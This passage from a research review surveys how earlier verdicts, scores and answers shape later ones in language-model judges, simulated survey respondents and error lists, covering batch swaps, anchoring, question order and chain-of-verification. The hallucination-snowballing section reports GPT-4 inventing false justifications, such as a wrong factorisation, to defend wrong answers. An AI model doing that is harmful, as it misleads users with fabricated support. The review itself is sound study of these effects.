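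The same reasoning shows that some decisions moved upwards for Gemma-4-E4B, which flagged 31% of comments in batches. Setting all earlier verdicts to the highest level changed 54% of its decisions. At most 31% could have changed from a flag to no flag, so at least 23% must have changed to a flag. Some decisions therefore moved towards the earlier verdicts, although others may have moved away from them.

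### Why the two effects do not add up

In all ten combinations, swapping both the texts and the verdicts changed fewer decisions than the two separate swaps added together. In seven of them, it changed fewer than either swap did alone.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a comment has a 0.90 probability of a flag in its original batch. Swapping only the texts lowers this to 0.50, and swapping only the verdicts lowers it to 0.60. If the two effects added up, swapping both would lower it by 0.40 + 0.30, to 0.20. But the second batch is a perfectly ordinary batch, and the model may give the comment 0.85 there. Xie and Alanwar measure the discrepancy as

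J = p(both swapped) − p(texts swapped) − p(verdicts swapped) + p(neither swapped)

Here J is 0.85 − 0.50 − 0.60 + 0.90 = 0.65, and it would be 0 if the effects were additive. If the four probabilities were unrelated, the average of J² would be twice the average squared change from a single swap. The measured ratio was close to 2 in nine of the ten combinations, ranging from 1.8 to 2.6. So changing only the texts or only the verdicts changed the probability almost as much as drawing a new batch.

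The researchers ruled out the limits of 0 and 1 on probabilities as the whole explanation for the effects failing to add up, though these limits make some failure unavoidable. If the effects added up on some hidden scale, new texts would move the probability in the same direction whichever verdicts accompanied them. In the example, new texts lower it from 0.90 to 0.50 with the old verdicts but raise it from 0.60 to 0.85 with the new ones. In 349 of 3,991 cases (8.7%), both matched probabilities (texts and verdicts both old or both new) were more than 0.2 above both mismatched ones, or more than 0.2 below them. Numerical noise could account for about 60 of these cases, or 115 on a pessimistic estimate.

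In 95% of the 349 cases, the model was less certain, with probabilities closer to 0.5, when the texts came from one batch and the verdicts from another. This supports the objection that the method itself may disrupt the model's judgments by placing a verdict beside a text it plainly does not fit, such as a top harm rating beside a friendly greeting. If so, the 7% to 23% figures could overstate how much earlier verdicts matter in a natural batch.

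Two of the finer edits largely avoid the problem. One replaces the earlier verdicts with those the model gave in separate queries, so each verdict is still the model's own opinion of the text beside it. This edit also alters fewer digits, since a model often gives an item the same verdict alone and in a batch. It changed 2% to 12% of decisions. Renaming the items in a batch changed 1.6% to 6.0% of decisions in the main experiment, less than this edit did in nine of the ten combinations.

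Having the model judge the target first removes the earlier verdicts but keeps all the texts. This changed 6% to 22% of decisions, though answering out of order is slightly unusual. Earlier verdicts therefore probably do influence later ones, but the effect in natural batches could well be smaller than the swaps suggest.

### An earlier score for the same text

Experiments that put an earlier score into the prompt show the direction of the effect more clearly. In 192,000 calls, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models rate 20 fixed answers to tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Some prompts included a random low score for a supposed previous attempt. For comparison, the models also rated each answer with no note and with a note that mentioned only a revision. The low scores reduced the ratings from seven of the eight models.

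GPT-4.1's ratings fell by 0.41 points, the second-largest drop after Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1 dropped by 0.23 to 0.27, and the other three models by less than 0.1. With a pass mark of 4, the share of passes fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and by 14 for GPT-4.1. The average drop was 0.05 points on code review, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 on the other kinds of task.

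On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a previous score. It did not fall further after a previous score of 1.0 than after 3.9, as it should have if the judge were anchoring on that number. The probability that the score began with a 5 fell from 0.93 to practically zero, whichever previous score the note gave. The judge seems to have reacted to being told that the answer had already been marked down, not to how low the previous score was.

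On a summarisation answer, each extra point in the previous score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27 points. This dependence on the score's value is anchoring in the strict sense, so the same model showed both patterns on different texts. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that separating the score's effect from that of the rest of the note would require a matching note with an irrelevant number.

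Step-by-step analysis did not help on this answer. A warning to disregard previous scores and revision notes, tested on the same answer, almost completely removed the dependence on the previous score's value, but the drop stayed about the same, at 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. An experimenter who varied only the previous score's value would have concluded that the warning worked.

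The clearest evidence that an earlier label pulls a model toward repeating it comes from a test on business messages, which human reviewers had sorted into three compliance categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when the prompt left out the classifier's wrong label and 11.3% when the prompt included it.

For 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers replaced its label with a randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-4.1's agreement with the supplied label rose by 7.3 percentage points, nearly as much as its accuracy fell. If GPT-4.1 had only become confused, its new errors would have been spread over both possible wrong labels. The warning did help here. With it, GPT-4.1 switched to the supplied wrong label on 7 of the 163 messages it had judged correctly, compared with 17 of 167 without it, and its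 accuracy no longer fell on average.

These tests are closer to a joint query for several scores on one text than to a batch of different texts, because the earlier judgment is about the same text. Unlike in a joint query, the judge did not write that earlier judgment.

### Verdicts on other items

When a model judges a batch of items, its earlier verdicts concern other items, and most of the evidence with a known direction shows contrast. In the threshold-priming experiment on search results, most models scored documents lower after highly relevant ones. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found a similar pattern in sequences of accept-or-reject decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one context each time.

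Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came straight after an acceptance. Part of this gap arises because each proposal appears only once per batch, so an acceptance leaves one fewer acceptable proposal among the remaining 29 than a rejection would. Even a judge with fixed opinions would show a gap of up to 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points, for this reason. The measured gap is 6.4 points, and its 95% interval of 3.9 to 8.9 lies above that limit.

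Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that allows for the quality of each proposal:

log-odds of acceptance = quality of the proposal + leniency of the batch + β (if the judge accepted the previous proposal) + γ (if the proposal comes first)

The estimate of β was negative for all three judges, so accepting one item made a judge less likely to accept the next. For Claude, the two verdicts before the most recent one had a similar effect. The researchers then used versions of the statistical model with up to three earlier verdicts to predict 100 new batches. Of 36 rates at which one verdict followed another, 34 fell within the predicted ranges.

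The variation in the leniency term looks less like contrast. For GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with a 50% chance of a favorable verdict in an average batch would have about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. Every batch held the same 30 proposals, so the variation must come from their order or from chance in the sampling. Early verdicts could produce it by pulling later ones in the same direction, but it could also have other causes.

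Nobody edited the verdicts in this experiment. Accepted proposals are usually good, so the judge may have been comparing the next proposal with the text of the accepted one rather than reacting to its own "accept".

Temkit's experiment with scripted conversations has the same limitation. The scripted answers about other items were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. Temkit describes the result as a pull towards the prevailing answer, strongest after mostly "no" answers, but the paper's scoring formula implies something else, so the direction of the effect needs careful interpretation.

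The formula scores each one-sided history by the change in its majority answer, so a negative score means that answer became less common. The score after mostly "no" answers was −0.113, so "no" was 11.3 percentage points less common than when the model judged the item alone. After an even split, "no" fell by 10.1 points. After mostly "yes" answers, "yes" rose by 5.3 points, so "no" fell there too. The headline average of about five points combines these scores, although a fall in "no" counts as negative after mostly "no" answers and positive after mostly "yes" answers. When every change is measured as a change in "no", the average is a fall of about nine points.

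Other results in the paper agree with this reading. In the most extreme examples, GPT-4.1 Nano called a comment inappropriate in all ten runs without a history and appropriate in all ten runs after a history of mostly "no" answers. The probability of "yes" on code-review items rose after both kinds of one-sided history, in both models for which Temkit measured it. In the code repository, Temkit describes an earlier version of the study and reports "Assimilation, not contrast", meaning a pull towards the history. The later paper reports a pull for items that deserve the prevailing answer and resistance for those that do not.

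According to the formula, any history made "yes" more likely, and a history of rejections had the largest effect. The two one-sided histories differed by about six points, which is a contrast effect. This difference does not isolate the effect of the verdicts. The scripted answers were accurate, so a history of "no" answers was also a history of bad code, and a borderline program may look better next to bad code.

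Much of the shift occurs even when the earlier answers are evenly split. On the code-review items, 50 evenly split judgments lowered the share of "no" answers by 30 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Fifty trivia questions lowered it by only 5 and 18 points, respectively, so the length of the conversation alone cannot explain most of the effect.

This also weakens Temkit's conclusion that five one-sided turns have the same effect anywhere in a conversation of 50. With those five turns at the start, at the end or spread throughout, the average shift for the two models was 36 to 39 points. Fifty evenly split turns produced an average shift of about 37.5 points, so the five one-sided turns may have added nothing.

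The pull in some of the edited answers and the contrast in these sequences may be compatible, because a judge trying to apply one standard throughout would show both. If its earlier verdicts are made harsher while the texts stay the same, the standard appears stricter, and the next verdict should be harsher too. If the earlier texts are worse and receive the low verdicts they deserve, the standard has not changed, and the next text may look better by comparison. This would also explain why low verdicts beside dashes had so little effect, since they reveal no standard. Counting the changed decisions in Xie and Alanwar's edited answers separately by direction could test this idea.

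## Survey questions answered in sequence

People also answer survey questions in sequence, and pollsters have long known that the order can change the answers. Many researchers now use language models as simulated respondents to predict what real people would say. They can compare the model's order effects with human ones, which the model perhaps ought to reproduce.

### Clinton and Gore

In September 1997, Gallup asked half of its respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then asked the same about Al Gore. The other half answered in the opposite order. Clinton got 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore got 68% and 60% respectively (Kang, 2026, *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*). The gap between the two men was 18 points when comparing answers to the first question, but only 3 points for the second.

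When people rated two politicians in sequence, each man's rating moved towards the other's, perhaps because people who have just judged one politician feel they should treat the other alike. Survey researchers call this the norm of evenhandedness. Other pairs of questions produce contrast, or subtraction, where people leave out of a later answer what they covered in an earlier one. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) tested one effect of each kind on 25,640 people in twelve countries and found both effects where certain necessary conditions held.

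### An equality between the two orders

Wang and Busemeyer (2013) proposed a model of such effects that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics, where the order of two measurements can affect the results. It predicts that respondents are equally likely to give the same answer to both questions (yes-yes or no-no) whichever question comes first. This prediction is called the QQ (quantum question) equality. The invented percentages below satisfy it.

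| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 45% | 55% |
| Yes to A, no to B | 10% | 5% |
| No to A, yes to B | 15% | 20% |
| No to both | 30% | 20% |
| **Same answer to both** | **75%** | **75%** |
| Yes to A in total | 55% | 60% |
| Yes to B in total | 60% | 75% |

Changing the order moves the total for B by 15 points and the total for A by 5, but the same-answer share is 75% in both orders (45 + 30 and 55 + 20). If the second column were 60, 5, 15 and 20, its same-answer share would be 80% and the equality would fail.

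Ordinary probability theory does not require the share of people who answer the two questions differently to be the same in both orders, because different people answer in each order. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) nevertheless found strong support for this equality in national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each, reported in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. In the Clinton–Gore poll, 22.1% of respondents gave different answers about the two men in one order and 22.5% in the other.

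A much simpler habit can produce the same equality. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If a and b are the shares who say yes to A and to B in first position, Kang shows that the chance of two different answers is

(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

Swapping a and b doesn't change the probability that the two answers differ, so the equality holds exactly. With a = 0.5, b = 0.7 and r = 0.3, the answers differ 35% of the time in both orders, even though B drops from 70% to 64% when it comes second and A rises from 50% to 56%. A model anchored on its first answer can therefore pass the test.

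If a respondent repeats a "yes" 40% of the time but a "no" only 20%, the two answers differ 37% of the time with A first and 33% with B first, so the rate is not the same in both orders. Simple repetition is a poor explanation of order effects in people anyway, because it predicts larger shifts for pairs whose first-position ratings are further apart. That relationship was almost absent in the human data, with a correlation of 0.04.

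### The audit of a language model

Kang applied the equality to one small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old American surveys, three were copies with the names changed (for example, Tony Blair and Gordon Brown replaced two Americans), and five were new, such as whether each of two job candidates should get an interview.

Kang asked the two questions in separate turns. After the first question, he read the probabilities of the two possible answers. For each possible answer, he then put that answer in the conversation as the model's reply, asked the second question, and read the probabilities again. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer that follows it gives the probabilities of all four outcomes for each question order, including outcomes the model would almost never produce by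 itself.

Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the equality by more than the allowed 2 percentage points, and five satisfied it. But 17 of the pairs were saturated, which Kang defined as one option having a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the measured points.

Saturation makes the verdicts hard to interpret. A model that always answers yes gives the same answer to both questions 100% of the time in either order, and one that always answers yes to A and no to B does so 0% of the time, so both satisfy the equality trivially. If reversing the order flips just one of these certain answers, the same-answer share can jump from 0 to 100%, which is a very large violation.

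The equality can hold even when the order effect is large, as it did in one of the five passes. With A first, the model said yes to both questions with probability 0.387 and no to both with probability 0.613. With B first, it always said no to both. The two answers never differed in either order, so the equality held, but putting B first lowered the probability of a yes to each question by 39 points. Across the audit, the shifts in the two answers added up to at least 30 points for 14 of the 18 pairs, compared with 15 points in the Clinton–Gore poll.

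The letters used for the answers also mattered. For 13 of the pairs, the model had to reply A or B, and Kang ran each pair with both assignments of letters to answers. On the Clinton–Gore pair, the chance that the model answered the two questions differently changed between question orders by −56 points with one assignment and +92 with the other. The reported violation of +18 is the average of the two. For four pairs, swapping the letters changed the verdict.

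Kang also asked the model to answer as "an average adult American survey respondent" of the relevant year, but seven of the eight pairs he tested this way were still saturated. The instruction may be part of the reason, since an average respondent presumably gives the majority's answer, and a faithful imitation of one could be near-certain even where the public is split. Either way, the probabilities of a single model under a single prompt did not reflect the spread of opinion in a population, and Kang recommends checking for saturation before interpreting the equality.

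*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested how a first answer affects a second in a larger experiment on 22 open-weight models, including the same model. Each model answered pairs of yes/no questions about 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. The experiment again spread the questions over several turns, and it inserted either "yes" or "no" as the model's first reply. Since the two conversations differed only in that word, the effect on the second answer must come from the verdict channel.

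In all three models without instruction training, a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely for most pairs of questions. In 15 of the 19 instruction-trained models, it made a second "yes" less likely for most pairs, though in several the split was nearly even. Some of this is sensible, because a yes to one question can be a reason to say no to another. But in Kang's model, a first "yes" made a second one more likely for 12% of pairs when the prompt described a survey respondent, and for 81% when it described a helpful assistant. The questions were the same, so the relationship between them cannot explain this difference. The direction of the effect found in an audit under one system prompt may therefore not hold under another.

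### Thirty-six questions in a single call

In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had models answer questions from South Korea's national media survey as invented personas, each with a written profile. The model answered the whole questionnaire for each persona in one generation, so this was a joint query in the strict sense.

Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the same 36 items four times for each persona to test whether question order affected the answers. Three passes used the order of the survey's codebook, and the fourth used a new random order for every persona. Of 1,144 personas, 1,141 had valid answers in all four passes. The table shows the items whose answers shifted significantly, with the real survey's results for comparison.

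| Says they use | Real survey (%) | Fixed order (%) | Random order (%) | Changed answer, fixed to fixed (%) | Changed answer, fixed to random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 69.8 | 33.4 | 60.1 | 13.6 | 32.1 |
| Paid subscriptions | 22.9 | 40.1 | 49.8 | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Generative AI | 13.8 | 41.1 | 46.9 | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| Social networks | 61.4 | 49.5 | 53.2 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Metaverse | 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

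On the item whose answers changed most, up to 14% of personas changed their answer between two fixed-order passes, and 32% changed it between a fixed and a random order. The repeated fixed pass is the right baseline because the software sampled each answer from the model's probabilities, so some answers would have changed even in the same order. Only the excess of about 18 points can be attributed to order. Kim and Cho also ran all the fixed passes on the same day. Comparing the random order with their main panel, generated two months earlier, could have confused order effects with changes to the hosted model.

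The totals also need to be compared with the baseline. On paid subscriptions, reordering raised the share of changed answers only from 11.3% to 14.7%, but it raised the total by almost 10 points. The totals from the two fixed-order passes differed by about 1 point, since random changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. The changes under random order must therefore have been mostly in one direction.

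Kim and Cho suggest that the fixed question order partly explains the low figure for short-form video. The question about it came straight after questions about streaming and YouTube, and was worded as if short-form video were a streaming service. If so, the model may have left out viewing it had already reported, which would be something like subtraction in human respondents. The experiment can't confirm this, because it again reordered questions and answers together.

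Random order reduced the average error against the real survey from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points over eight indicators. All of that improvement came from short-form video, where shuffling removed a bad effect of the question's position. On the other seven indicators, the average error rose by about 1.5 points, mainly because the model overstated subscriptions and AI use even more than before.

### Personality tests with a memory

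Personality questionnaires ask many similar questions, so earlier answers can influence later ones. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a 120-item test over several turns, keeping all earlier questions and answers in the conversation. Each item describes a habit, and the model rates how accurately it applies. Averaging these ratings gives scores for five traits, including openness and extraversion.

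Researchers tried three question orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed much the same, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when questions were grouped by trait. Gemini and Llama gave identical answers whenever the researchers repeated the test unchanged, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the changes. Question order may still have affected the GPT models, since trait averages can hide changes in individual answers.

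A second test helps explain the difference. The researchers replaced every earlier answer in the conversation with the neutral middle option, which the models had normally picked for only two or three items. The two GPT models then chose it for 30 to 35 of the 120 items, while Gemini and Llama chose it every time. The models whose profiles depended on order were therefore the ones that copied the inserted answers most often. All four models are now old, and two of each kind is a small sample.

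Keeping the history also made answers much more consistent and slightly more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer under all three orderings of the answer options for 45% of items without the history and 91% with it. In another test, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo played 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had rated. With the history, the average error against those ratings fell from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 8.21 for random answers.

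### Choosing the order on purpose

If earlier answers influence later ones, a good order might make the later ones more accurate. *SCBO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to predict real people's survey answers from their demographic profile and a few of their other answers. It groups questions on similar subjects and has the model answer each group in one generation. Within a group, the model starts with the questions most like those the person has already answered, on the theory that these are easiest and that correct early answers will help with the harder ones.

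Answering survey questions in sequence beat asking one question per prompt in 46 of 48 comparisons, across four surveys, four models and three amounts of background information. For example, with GPT-4.1 and the least background information, accuracy on the World Values Survey rose from 49.1% to 53.0%. The method also used about 58% fewer prompt tokens per question on average. This result runs against the usual worry about batching, discussed earlier for unrelated items, but here the questions are about the same person and are grouped deliberately.

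It is less clear how much of the gain comes from order. In tests on the World Values Survey, randomizing the order of questions within groups lowered accuracy, but randomizing the groups lowered it more. The random-order version also shuffled the person's known answers in the prompt, so its loss may come partly from the order in which the model read those answers. Grouped questions also share their background information, so the model sees more of the person's real answers than it would in a separate query. Li and colleagues did not test a version that kept the same grouping, order and background information but hid the model's earlier predictions, so how much those predictions contribute to the gain remains unknown.

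### When a simulated respondent should be consistent

Exam verdicts should be independent of one another, but a model simulating a survey respondent should treat its earlier answers as part of that person's description and keep later answers consistent with them. A profile such as "retired teacher, 68, lives in Busan" fits many people, and they would not all answer alike. Once the model samples "no" to a question about owning a smartphone, it is portraying someone without one, and a later "yes" to using a messaging app every day would be odd.

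Whether a model sees its earlier answers matters when a researcher wants to relate one person's answers to each other. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained models on two large surveys, one of personal values and one of teachers' confidence in their work. Some models answered each question separately, and others answered in sequence with their earlier answers in view. The paper judged the models partly by Cronbach's alpha, which is high when a person's answers to related questions are consistent. In one comparison on the values survey, the average error in alpha was 0.363 for separate answers and 0.084 for sequential ones.

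In 11 of 12 settings, however, the sequential models reproduced the share of people choosing each option less accurately than the separate models did. A researcher who only needs those shares is therefore better off asking the questions separately, while one who wants to sort respondents into types needs to ask them in sequence. Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches by generating many complete questionnaires in random orders and selecting among them so that the shares matched the separate model's predictions. Keeping each questionnaire whole preserved the links between its answers, and the combined method had a lower error in alpha than the sequential models in all 12 settings.

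The effect of earlier answers also depends on whether they came from the respondent or the model. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes a prompt that contains a Baltimore resident's actual answers from 2025, followed by a fixed list of new questions to answer in one generation. Agreement with the actual answers is desirable because they are evidence about that resident. But the model's answers to the first new questions are only predictions, and their mistakes can spread to later answers, as in a classifier chain.

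Consistency is desirable only up to a point, because real people contradict themselves and respond to question order. A researcher who wants to forecast the result of a planned survey should give the model the questions in the order that people will see, since any order effect will be part of the result. Kim and Cho used a fixed order that did not reproduce the items' positions in the much longer Korean survey, so even a perfect imitation of a Korean respondent could have given different answers from the real ones. These studies do not settle whether models respond to order as people do, because Kang had no full human answer tables to compare with the model's, and Kim and Cho had no human group that answered in random order.

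## Lists of claims and faults, checked together or one at a time

A questionnaire's questions are fixed in advance, but when a user asks a model to list the bugs in a program, the model determines the entries, their order and where the list ends. The same is true of label lists, where the model's probabilities gave little indication of when a list would end. The model can list a bug that doesn't exist or omit one that does. An earlier entry could contribute to either error, by making a similar false entry more likely or by making the list look complete.

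The best-known evidence that one mistake leads to another comes from explanations, which are also series of claims that the model chooses for itself.

### Answering before working it out

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. The second asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one given city to another. The correct answer was always yes for the first set and no for the other two.

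Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and testing whether a number is prime or tracing a route probably needs more. The first word was therefore often a guess, which the model then had to explain. GPT-4 answered 83.4% of the questions incorrectly and ChatGPT 60.1%. All the questions in a set had the same right answer, so these rates may partly reflect a bias towards "yes" or "no".

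After a wrong answer, the models always made up a justification. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9685. In a new session, it correctly denied that 13 was a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern hallucination snowballing, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when they were presented alone, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. ChatGPT's rate ranged from 37% for its false factors to 97% for its invented flights.

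These recognition rates are weaker evidence than they look. The test included only false claims, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Checking one proposed factor is also easier than deciding whether a number has any.

Changing the prompt gives better evidence that most of the original errors came from answering too early. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the same questions, the average error rate fell to 3.9% for GPT-4 and 9.4% for ChatGPT. The remaining errors still fitted the snowballing pattern. Of GPT-4's 58 wrong answers, 55 contained a false step that the model rejected when asked about it separately. The same was true of 123 of ChatGPT's 141 wrong answers.

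A judge that starts its review with "this translation has several serious errors" has committed itself in much the same way, and may then invent errors to match. Asking for the faults before the overall verdict removes that pressure, but each fault listed may still affect the next.

### Mistakes planted in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, edited the models' earlier words to see what would change, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. They used a simple adding task. The prompt assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. In each turn, the user named a word and the model added its number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

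The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. The conversation was the same length in every condition, so length can't explain this decline.

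Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were an exception, as their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers. For models without thinking, removing the earlier turns from the conversation reduced the problem, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

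This is good evidence that a model's mistakes can cause more mistakes through the verdict channel, and that some reasoning models resist this. But adding numbers over many turns is quite different from listing faults in one answer. A reasoning model can ignore its old totals when it looks up the next number, whereas a reviewer has to keep track of the faults it has already named to avoid repeating them.

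False statements from other sources can also mislead recent models. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models 460 science and programming questions with either true background or background containing one planted falsehood. The falsehoods lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%. Models rarely both corrected the falsehood and reached the right answer. Because the falsehoods were in the prompt, this result concerns the text channel and is most relevant to systems that feed one model's list of claims to another.

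### Errors in long answers

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long factual answers, which are closer to an open list, and split them into separate claims. Claude checked each claim by searching the web. For every model, Chakrabarti estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and how much that share had grown by the end. The table gives the results for the Qwen3 family on questions about many subjects. Its last column multiplies the first two to give a rough rise in percentage points.

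| Model | Unsupported at the start (%) | Relative rise by the end (%) | Approximate rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0 | 13.9 | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3 | 48.5 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 86.6 | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2 | 96.6 | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7 | 82.1 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1 | 152.8 | 17 |

Bigger models can still be far more accurate at the end of an answer, where roughly 28% of the 32B model's claims are unsupported, compared with about 72% of the 0.6B model's. Chakrabarti nonetheless concludes that bigger models are less reliable because their answers deteriorate faster. Their errors do rise faster in relative terms, partly because the biggest model starts with so few, but the rise in percentage points is greatest for the 4B model.

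Unsupported claims also tended to follow one another. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8B model, the ratio was 1.71. The small model's ratio could not have been high, since 74% of its claims were unsupported even after a supported one. But the odds ratio, which has no such ceiling, also rose, from about 1.4 to 2.4.

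Runs of false claims may occur because part of an answer is harder, not because one false claim causes the next. For example, an answer about a town may move from its well-known history to its obscure local politics, where several claims in a row will be harder to get right. Chakrabarti found the same pattern in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so differences between wholly easy and wholly hard topics can't explain it, but differences between parts of the same answer still could.

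He also intervened during writing by running a stronger model alongside the one being tested, to give its own probabilities for each next token. Where the two models disagreed strongly, the software lowered the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%, depending on the model. Doing this only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the unsupported claims that would have followed.

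The intervention shows that a model can often avoid a second false claim even when the first is still in its context. It doesn't show what would have happened without the first, because the software left that claim in place and also drew on a stronger model's knowledge. Replacing the false claim with a true one and letting the model continue unaided would test this directly. All the models also ran with thinking switched off, the setting where Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes spread.

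### Does accuracy fall further down a list?

Later claims in Chakrabarti's answers were less accurate, and the same could easily be true of later entries in a list of faults. As with second labels, lower accuracy alone would be weak evidence of an order effect, because a model may start with what it is surest of.

Suppose a reviewer suspects five bugs, which have a 95%, 85%, 70%, 55% and 40% chance of being real. If it lists them from most to least likely, the expected accuracy falls from 95% in first place to 40% in fifth, even though no entry has influenced any other. If it lists them in random order, the expected accuracy is 69% in every place.

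Comparing positions in a list also changes which texts are compared. Only lists with at least ten entries have a tenth, and those lists may come from unusually bad programs or from answers that list unusually many trivial faults.

No study of critiques, code-review comments or translation-error lists appears to have separated the effect of an item's position in the list from the model's tendency to put the surest item first. The closest evidence comes from comparing short lists with long ones.

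Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 review 1,438 changes to Go programs in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*. In one condition, the model named only the most important issue. In the other, it listed every issue it could find, ranked by importance. To score a comment, they gave it to a second model that edits code and counted a match if the edit was identical to the one human developers finally made.

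The single comment produced a match for 17.15% of the changes. At least one comment on the full list produced a match for 21.83%, but the lists averaged 3.1 comments. If each successful list had one matching comment, about 7% of the listed comments matched. The other 93% were not necessarily wrong, since the human reviewers' comments matched only 36.09% of the time. The full list gave a developer more useful comments in total, but also many more to read.

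The gain also shows that the model sometimes noticed the human reviewer's concern but did not consider it the most important. Because the prompt asked for a ranking, any drop in matches down the list would reflect both the quality of the ranking and any effect of the earlier comments.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for models that critique code. Longer critiques cover more problems but are also more likely to include invented problems and trivial complaints. The extra entries may be worse because the model has run out of real bugs, because it has already written a long critique, or both.

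An experiment could separate these explanations by first collecting a model's list of suspected faults, then asking for a verdict on each in several random orders. Each fault would appear early in some lists and late in others, so average accuracy at each position would no longer depend on the model's confidence in the faults there. Testing whether earlier entries affect which faults the model lists next would instead require stopping the list partway, replacing an entry and letting the model continue.

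### Draft, questions, answers, revision

A user can have the model check the entries in a list one at a time, even if nobody knows how much of the error comes from earlier entries. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this with one model and no search engine.

The model first answers the request as usual. In the paper's example, ChatGPT names politicians born in New York, and its draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. It then writes questions to test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" Next, it answers that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston. Finally, it uses these answers to write a new list, keeping Trump and dropping the other two.

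The third step is the one that matters for order effects, because a model that can see its draft while answering may repeat the draft's mistakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared three versions that differ in what the model can see when it answers a question.

| Version | Sees the draft? | Sees the other questions? | Sees the other answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | Earlier ones | Earlier ones |
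| Two-step | No | All of them | Earlier ones |
| Factored | No | No | No |

In the joint version, the model writes all the questions and answers in one generation, with each answer directly after its question. In the two-step version, all the questions go into a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt, which takes more computation.

No version fully removes the draft's influence, because the model wrote the questions with the draft in view. "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" reveals that her name is on the list, and "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" would also reveal where the draft said she was born. On one of the list tasks, yes/no questions worked less well than open ones in the factored version, with a precision (the share of names on the final list that are correct) of 0.19 against 0.22. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the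 claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, ChatGPT usually rejected false claims, so the result seems to depend heavily on the kind of question.

### How much hiding the draft helped

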